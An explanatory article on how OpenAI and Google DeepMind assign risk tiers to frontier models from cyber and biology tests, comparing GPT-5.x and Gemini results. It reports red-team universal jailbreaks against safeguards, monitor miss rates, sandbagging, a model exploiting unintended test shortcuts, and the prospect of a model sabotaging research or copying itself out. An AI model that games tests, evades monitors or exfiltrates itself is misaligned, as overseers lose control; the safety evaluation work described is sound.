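# How AI developers assign risk tiers to new frontier models by comparing them with earlier ones

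## How test results become a risk tier

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Before releasing one, the large developers test how well it does work that could cause mass harm if misused, mainly in hacking and biology. They compare the scores with limits they set beforehand and with the scores of their own earlier models, then place the new model in a risk tier, such as High or Critical at OpenAI. Developers assign a tier for each area of danger, so the same model can be High for biology and below High for hacking. The tier determines what the developer must do before release, such as monitor users, restrict access to the riskiest functions or guard the model's parameters against theft.

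Developers set out their rules for turning test results into risk tiers in a document called a frontier safety framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide for AI companies, describes the core idea, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if the protections are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists other features that these frameworks share, including an intention not to underestimate a model in testing and some form of outside oversight. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google's framework adds early-warning "alert thresholds" below its main ones.

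Regulators have mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can calculate this figure before testing the model, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. Developers base their tiers on the model's abilities, which requires testing.

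### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's framework is a convenient example because it is fairly short and explicit about who decides. The first version was published in December 2023, and the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still rating models under the second version in September 2026, although by then it had announced a rewrite, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and Europe and does use compute thresholds.

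Assigning a risk tier starts with defining the harm to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company deliberately set this threshold high, and routine phishing and opportunistic ransomware fall below it. For each area that could lead to severe harm, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who could do the damage, how they could do it, and where an AI model would help them.

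An area gets this treatment only if its risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- Tests can measure the abilities that matter for it.
- The harm would be severe in the sense just given.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
- It strikes at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

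OpenAI assigns risk tiers in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It also studies five other areas without assigning them tiers, including sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to enter a tier. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The first version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they did not affect its decisions.

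Three terms help explain the cybersecurity thresholds. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have no fix for. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that remains dangerous to anyone who has not installed the fix.

| Tier | What the model can do in cybersecurity (either ability is enough) | When safeguards must be in place |
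|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Before release |
| Critical | Find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | During development as well |

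The High tier largely concerns the number of attacks. Attackers of this kind already exist, and a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep them from running many more attacks. The Critical tier covers models that enable attacks defenders could not have prepared for. OpenAI's rule for that tier was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The first model it placed there was Astra, which it announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

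None of these descriptions contains a number, so they don't specify how hard "reasonably hardened" is. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and argues that, if "automating" is read literally, a model could make human hackers vastly more productive and still stay below High because it automated nothing from end to end. The tier therefore depends heavily on the tests used in place of the written threshold and on the people who interpret the results.

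### Automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. For each test, the company sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability threshold. It can then order a slower and more expensive "deep dive", which may involve experts probing the model by hand, laboratory studies, or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI relies on automated tests partly because they are faster. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep pace.

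OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company set the indicative threshold for one of its biology tests. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.) Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and planted realistic errors in them, producing 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve independent experts then took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. A model that scores above it is better than roughly four in five of those experts at finding faults in unpublished lab procedures. The score alone cannot establish whether such a model could also help a novice make a known biological weapon, which is the capability the High threshold for biology is about.

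Test scores can also understate a model's ability if testers don't do enough to bring it out. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve tools, prompts, computing budget or extra training. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may build a better scaffold after release.

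Refusals can distort a comparison between two models if testers ignore them. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on biology knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer 30% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.1% of the time, which made GPT-5.2 Thinking look less able than it was. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides on tiers. This adjustment can move a model across a threshold. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on the same test, just below the 80% that a panel of experts reached by consensus, but OpenAI found that it beat the experts when refusals were counted as successes.

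### GPT-5.3-Codex, from threat model to release

OpenAI took GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, through every step of the chain. For the threat model, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each skill with a test.

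OpenAI tested models' ability to find exploits with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking exercises in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. It once reported results on high-school, college and professional challenges but now uses only the professional ones, because models had become too good at the rest. Testers call a test saturated when every model scores near the maximum and the results no longer distinguish between them.

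To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in the zero-day setting, where the model receives a general task and has to find the flaw on its own. In the easier "one-day" setting, the model gets a description of the flaw, as an attacker would with an N-day. To test whole attacks, OpenAI used its own cyber range, an emulated network with 15 scenarios.

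How often a model may try makes a large difference to its score. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge one time in five has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single attempt (pass@1) and about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12). OpenAI reports pass@12 for the CTF challenges, which approximates the model's peak ability. For CVE-Bench it reports pass@1, averaged over three runs, to measure whether the model succeeds on the first attempt, because an attacker who needs a dozen attempts is more likely to be detected. The cyber range has a lenient standard, since one success in 16 trials counts as a pass.

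GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the CTF challenges. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%, and passed 80% of the cyber range scenarios, up from 53%. This made it the first OpenAI model to clear the thresholds on all three tests.

Passing all three tests did not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. The CTF challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range has no active defenders, whereas the written threshold refers to reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI therefore regards passing all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. Irregular, a security laboratory that evaluated the model separately, had mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, 86% to 68%, did slightly worse on vulnerability research, 72% to 75%, and solved none of a set of multi-stage scenarios.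 Irregular's results alone could have supported keeping the model in its predecessor's tier. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had that level of ability. It used the same reasoning one tier up in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

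OpenAI staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score above an indicative threshold does not determine the tier by itself.

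A High rating requires a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains despite them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A two-stage monitor checked users' requests and the model's outputs, and OpenAI kept a running record of risky behaviour for each account. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity through a trusted-access programme, which gives security researchers and other vetted users abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public.

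Testers got past some of these safeguards before release. Red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got past the monitor on all six harmful test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find, that monitoring can still catch people who use them, and that the company can fix the ones that become public. The first argument looks weaker than the other two because the Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak.

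The advisory group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model. That same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can also decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board may reverse a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits OpenAI for pairing capabilities with safeguards, but criticises it for not publishing the criteria by which the advisory group judges risk and for making the link from each threshold to its safeguards only a "guideline". The tests are fairly well specified, but outsiders have to rely on a few people inside the company to judge the results and decide on release.

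### Three baselines, and a threshold of 80

Developers judge whether a model is more dangerous by comparing it with its predecessor, with a world without such AI, and with the rival models that people can already use. It is easy to switch between these baselines without noticing.

OpenAI bases its thresholds mainly on a comparison with the world without such AI. For biology, it asks whether the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. Keeping the year fixed lets OpenAI measure the total gain across successive models. If each new model helps a novice only slightly more than the last, none will look like a big step over its predecessor, and a company that relied on that comparison alone could reach a dangerous model without ever stopping.

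Rival models affect the safeguards OpenAI requires more than the tier it assigns. The advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Under a marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, though OpenAI's own model would still be rated High.

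OpenAI's framework refers to a model's predecessor in its rules about what to test, not in its cybersecurity thresholds. The framework applies to an incremental update if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability. A fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its ability has risen significantly. The predecessor is also the most convenient comparison, since the company has usually run the same tests on it already, though it sometimes has to choose which earlier model to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares that model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because no GPT-5.3 Thinking existed.

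Tiers are defined by what a model can do, not by how much it has improved on the previous model, so a large gain may leave the tier unchanged while a small one raises it. Suppose a hacking test has a maximum score of 100 and a threshold of 80, and assume for simplicity that it measures the dangerous ability perfectly. If one model scores 40 and its successor scores 70, the successor is far better at hacking but stays in the same tier because 70 is below 80. If another model scores 78 and its successor scores 82, the successor enters the higher tier and needs the safeguards that go with it, even though the difference would be hard to notice in everyday use.

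The thirty-point gain still matters because, at that pace, the next model will pass 80. The developer therefore has good reason to test more closely and start building safeguards now. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards begins once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally determined that it does. Because no test is perfect, a four-point gain across the line should also prompt the developer to check whether the line is in the right place and whether the gain is more than noise.

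OpenAI's record contains something close to both cases. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports the first, in which GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The tier did not change despite the 49-point gain. OpenAI judged the newer model stronger than its predecessors but still below the High threshold, partly because it made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench for the sustained operation that threshold describes.

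GPT-5.3-Codex nearly fits the second case. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex's CTF score and scored three points higher on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure, so the threshold apparently lay between its 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. Each of the 34 challenges was run three times, so three percentage points is about three of 102 runs. The much larger rise on the cyber range makes the High rating look less marginal than the CVE-Bench scores alone would.

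The 49-point jump instead affected how OpenAI prepared for new models. In December 2025, when none of its models had yet reached High for cybersecurity, the company told Axios that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level.

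## OpenAI's first High ratings for cybersecurity, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, partly because it could work on a task for longer. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a long hacking task easily exceeds it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could continue a task across several windows through a process called compaction, and OpenAI credited this process for the model's better results on long coding and cybersecurity tasks.

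Fouad Matin of OpenAI made a similar point to Axios in December, calling models' ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the company's warning about future models. He added that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this makes possible. A model can improve a great deal on capture-the-flag challenges without getting any better at hiding from defenders.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but called it very capable in cybersecurity and expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated both judgments for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), OpenAI promised to plan as though each new model could reach High. The promise had some effect before any model was rated High, as OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.2-Codex in response to its greater hacking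 ability.

GPT-5.3-Codex came out eight weeks after the December post, and OpenAI says the model's cybersecurity safeguards had taken months to build. If the company had waited for a test result before starting on them, it would have had to delay the model or release it without the protections its tier required.

### Two descriptions of High

The December post also explained what High means, but its wording differs from the framework's.

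| | Framework (April 2025) | Post (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Develops working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems |
| Whole attacks | Automates operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets | Meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |

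The post sets a stricter bar for exploits than the framework does. A model that automatically exploited publicly known flaws in neglected web servers could be rated High under the framework, because real attackers use such flaws. It would not meet the post's description, which requires a zero-day and a well-defended target.

For whole attacks, the post sets a lower bar for the model's role, because helping a skilled crew is easier than replacing it. A model that only assisted human intruders could be High under the post, though a literal reading of the framework would put it below that level. However, the framework defines High as removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including" by the two kinds of automation, so it could also cover very powerful assistance.

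Read strictly, the December post's description of exploits also leaves little space between High and Critical, which involves developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, it cited the framework's wording. A reader who knew the High tier only from the post might have expected a High model to have broken into well-defended systems, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

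### GPT-5.3-Codex passes three tests

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first release rated High for cybersecurity, and it had already cleared the indicative thresholds on all three tests.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier models | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF | Finding and exploiting flaws | GPT-5.2-Codex: about the same | No material change |
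| CVE-Bench | Consistency against real web applications | GPT-5.2-Codex: 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Whole attacks on an emulated network | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 60%; GPT-5.2 Thinking: 47%; GPT-5.2-Codex: 53% | 80% |

In a post quoted by SQ Magazine, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first that "hits 'high'". But according to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the capability threshold and gave the rating only as a precaution.

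GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over earlier models is clearest on the cyber range, but the percentages exaggerate it. OpenAI added four scenarios for this release and did not run them on GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose 47% score counts them as failures. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from three months earlier. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking seven. The lead was larger on the four new scenarios, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed two and the two earlier Codex models passed none.

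The details of those runs support the rating better than the totals do. Earlier models had solved one of the new scenarios only when testers gave them a key piece of information, which GPT-5.3-Codex worked out alone. In one of the older scenarios, it was the first model OpenAI had seen reliably coordinate an attack over an unstable connection. It also found two unintended shortcuts in the range. After OpenAI closed them, the model solved one of the affected scenarios by the intended route and failed the other. It still failed the hardest scenarios that test evading defences, which bear most directly on hardened targets.

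Irregular, an outside laboratory, found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had kept below High, beat GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks, 100% to 86%, and on vulnerability research, 80% to 72%. These scores suggest that the two models belonged in the same tier, although the set-up may explain part of the difference, because Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and GPT-5.2 Thinking in Irregular's own scaffold.

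The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, also had early access. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). This is better evidence that the model can sustain an operation than its CTF score, which was unchanged from GPT-5.2-Codex.

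### What a precautionary rating requires

For a public release, a precautionary High rating requires the same safeguards as a confirmed one, including the Safeguards Report and protection of the model's parameters from theft. If the model turns out to be weaker than feared, the main harm is to security professionals whose legitimate requests the safeguards block. But if OpenAI wrongly rated a dangerous model below High, attackers could use it without those safeguards.

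OpenAI can in principle withdraw such a rating when it gets better evidence. It also rates its models High for biology as a precaution, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that laboratory studies of how much the models help people may eventually change that rating.

OpenAI was less cautious about its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model with strong hacking skills could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company if it were inclined to, and OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards for internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it lacked a robust test and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of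 command-line tasks.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to require safeguards for the public release, but it did not require them internally because of uncertainty about autonomy. It did monitor staff use of its coding models, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring took place only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks.

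### The start of Trusted Access for Cyber

Defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, so OpenAI could not simply block all discussion of hacking. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with lower-risk work such as security education. For riskier work that could serve either side, such as large-scale scanning, it trained the model to help as much as it could without giving the most dangerous details. It also trained the model to refuse destructive or unauthorised actions against other people's systems.

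The monitor that backed up this training caught 88.8% of the risky responses in a deliberately difficult set of examples, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually risky. OpenAI accepted the false alarms because it preferred blocking some innocent work to missing dangerous work. Red-teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for requests and answers that the monitor misjudged, and found 132 that it should have blocked.

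Trusted Access for Cyber was partly an attempt to spare legitimate users this trouble. OpenAI had promised such a programme in its December post, and The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.2-Codex with Enhanced Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes an invite-only pilot alongside that model. The broader pilot began on the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request looks the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them, and verifying the user's identity gives OpenAI more information for judging it.

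Ordinary logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber functions by default and faced the identity check only if they often used the riskier ones. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to an invite-only tier. Verified users were still monitored and could lose access if they kept seeking harmful help. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work with its models.

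OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user might pass the vetting and that a banned user might return under another identity. It also acknowledged that an attacker might get some help by splitting a large operation into requests that each look harmless, a risk it described as under-studied.

The programme grew with later models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defenders.

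### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking High for cybersecurity. It then gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI previewed them to selected partners on 26 June 2026 and released them generally on 9 July. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the US government had asked for the limited release, and that OpenAI did not want this to become the normal procedure.

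By then, models had solved most of the old CTF challenges. OpenAI assembled a harder set of 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of compute, so scores on it cannot be compared with the earlier 27% and 76%. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives results for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | What it measures | Luna | Terra | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF, harder set | Professional-level hacking challenges | 85.2% | 91.8% | 96.7% | 88.1% |
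| SEC-Bench Pro | Finding flaws in complex software | 48.9% | 57.7% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress from a known flaw towards a full exploit | 33.2% | 52.9% | 73.5% | 47.9% |

All three models exceeded the High threshold on the CTF challenges, the only test in this table for which OpenAI set one. They share a tier even though Luna's ExploitBench score is less than half of Sol's, because High covers everything between its own threshold and Critical. Luna's CTF score falls between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both of which OpenAI had already rated High. The smallest model of a new generation can easily be in the same tier as the flagship if the previous flagship was in that tier too.

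Another test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. The launch post's results table lists 33.7% for Sol and 15.1% for GPT-5.5, but Sol had a six-hour limit and GPT-5.5 had a two-hour limit. With two hours, Sol scored 24.9%.

OpenAI's language about the rating had also become firmer. In February it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, but in July it cited important evidence that Sol had High capability and wrote that Terra and Luna reached the threshold. Outside tests support Sol's rating fairly well on finding and exploiting flaws. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that Irregular set on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, some of them with high-impact zero-days in widely used systems. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe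 of these flaws, so finding them did not show that Sol had reached a new threshold.

The evidence on whole attacks is weaker than the evidence on exploits. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The Institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to them. Such networks don't seem to be "reasonably hardened", but the framework requires only one of its two abilities.

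To check whether Sol reached the Critical tier, OpenAI had it search for flaws in hardened, widely used software, including the Chromium and Firefox browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete working one. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI then applied the result to Terra and Luna, reasoning that weaker models could not be Critical if Sol was not. This reasoning is sound as long as the two smaller models are weaker at everything that matters for Critical. OpenAI inferred that they are from other tests, such as the CTF challenges.

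Luna's place in the High tier became harder to explain in August, when OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's accompanying report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), puts the new Luna below the High threshold on CVE-Bench. Luna also passed only eight of 13 cyber range scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed ten of the same 13, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was rated below High, had passed seven according to results published in February. OpenAI had said that month that a model must excel on all three tests to count as High. The new Luna did not, but OpenAI kept it in the tier. This was the cautious choice for a borderline model, but it means OpenAI did not lower a model's rating for a result that would once have kept it out of High.

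### Different safeguards within one tier

All three GPT-5.6 models have refusal training, a two-stage monitor and account-level enforcement. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which detect patterns inside the model as it generates an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. Luna has no activation classifiers, presumably because it is less capable.

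Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI expected this to disrupt some legitimate work, so it let users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It also gave individual trusted access members until 1 September to secure their accounts with hardware-backed passkeys or lose access to its most cyber-capable models.

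OpenAI concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks, which work throughout an attack. A serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow, laborious progress. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The most effective one let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero.

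That zero applies to a single attack that OpenAI already knew about. The AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. It expected further work to find similar ones, even after OpenAI had fixed those it reported. However, the Institute had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

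## Google's alert thresholds and the Gemini models

OpenAI had to start work on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex before any test showed that the model needed them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans for a similar early start in its rules. It sets an alert threshold below each of its main danger levels, and when a model crosses that threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a plan. Google's leading models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, were above the alert threshold for cybersecurity but below the danger level.

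Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines its main thresholds, Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), as capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main routes to such harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. There is a TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another for models that might escape human control, but none for cybersecurity.

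| Level | What it indicates | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| TCL | Without safeguards, a risk of significant harm | Adds safeguards and reviews the remaining risk |
| Alert threshold | The model, or one soon after it, may reach a CCL | Analyses the model more closely and makes a response plan |
| CCL | Without safeguards, a heightened risk of severe harm | Adds safeguards, reviews the remaining risk with a safety case, and protects the model's parameters to a recommended level |

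### From a new version to a rating

Google normally runs a full set of danger tests, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Repeating every test on every later version would be slow, so Google checks those versions for a material capability change. It looks at a version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add quick versions of the danger tests. Google runs a new full assessment if the version has meaningfully new or stronger abilities and Google believes they could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

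Google DeepMind compares a new model with the last version that went through a full assessment, which may be several versions back. Like OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, this method can detect a series of gains that would each look minor compared with the previous version. Updates can come quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on 3.7 Flash.

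The framework gives no figure for how large a change must be to count as material. General benchmarks could also miss an improvement limited to hacking. The quick tests for dangerous capabilities might catch it, but Google doesn't commit to running them every time.

A full assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", tests built around specific ways of doing harm. Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker might add. It then compares the results with the alert threshold, which it sets low enough to flag a model whose successors might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A model that reaches one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, by contrast, may already be in the higher tier.

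The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve. Assume again that a test measures the dangerous ability perfectly. If the CCL corresponds to a score of T and models might gain up to g points before the next assessment, then

alert threshold ≤ T − g

If the danger level is 80 and scores can rise by up to 30 points between tests, the alert threshold should be no higher than 50. A model that scores 70 is still below the danger level, but it sets off the alert. If progress speeds up and the gains grow, Google has to lower the alert threshold or test more often, and the framework allows for both. In practice, an alert threshold need not be a single score, because Google may also use expert judgment.

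Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, which can mean raising it.

### The cyber CCL and its safeguards

Google's one CCL for cybersecurity is Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it provides enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. Expected harm combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do, so a model could reach the CCL by making severe attacks more frequent without making any of them more damaging.

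Google's definition doesn't name any abilities to look for, whereas OpenAI's High threshold names some, such as automating an attack from start to finish. The omission makes Google's definition harder to satisfy on a technicality, but also harder for an outsider to check, because someone has to estimate how much additional harm a given test score implies.

For a model at this CCL, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect the model's parameters, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. This level builds on the second level of a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. These may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a 24-hour response team. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that higher security would slow innovation too much,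 given that defenders can also automate their work and society can adapt after a theft.

Google must also review the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It tests how well the safeguards resist attack and considers how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rival models already allow. If the model reaches a CCL, the review must also include a safety case, an argument that the severe risk is now acceptable, presented so that others can assess it. An internal governance body, which the framework doesn't name, has to accept the review before Google releases the model outside the company. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google does not require this review for internal use.

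### Gemini 3 Pro and two sets of hacking tests

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under version 3.0 of the framework, which already had CCLs and alert thresholds. It ran some of its tests, including the CBRN set, on a slightly earlier version of the model. Its capability check showed no material change in the final version, so it kept those results and did limited extra CBRN testing as a precaution. It ran the main hacking tests on the final version.

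Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company connects those tests to harm. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If one stage makes up half the cost of an attack and AI can cheaply automate 40% of that stage, the whole attack becomes about 20% cheaper. Google's tests are meant to measure how much of this saving a model could deliver.

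The older set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and covers the research, toolmaking, tool use and concealment that an attack requires. Each challenge tests one bottleneck task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, against six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The result put the model above the alert threshold.

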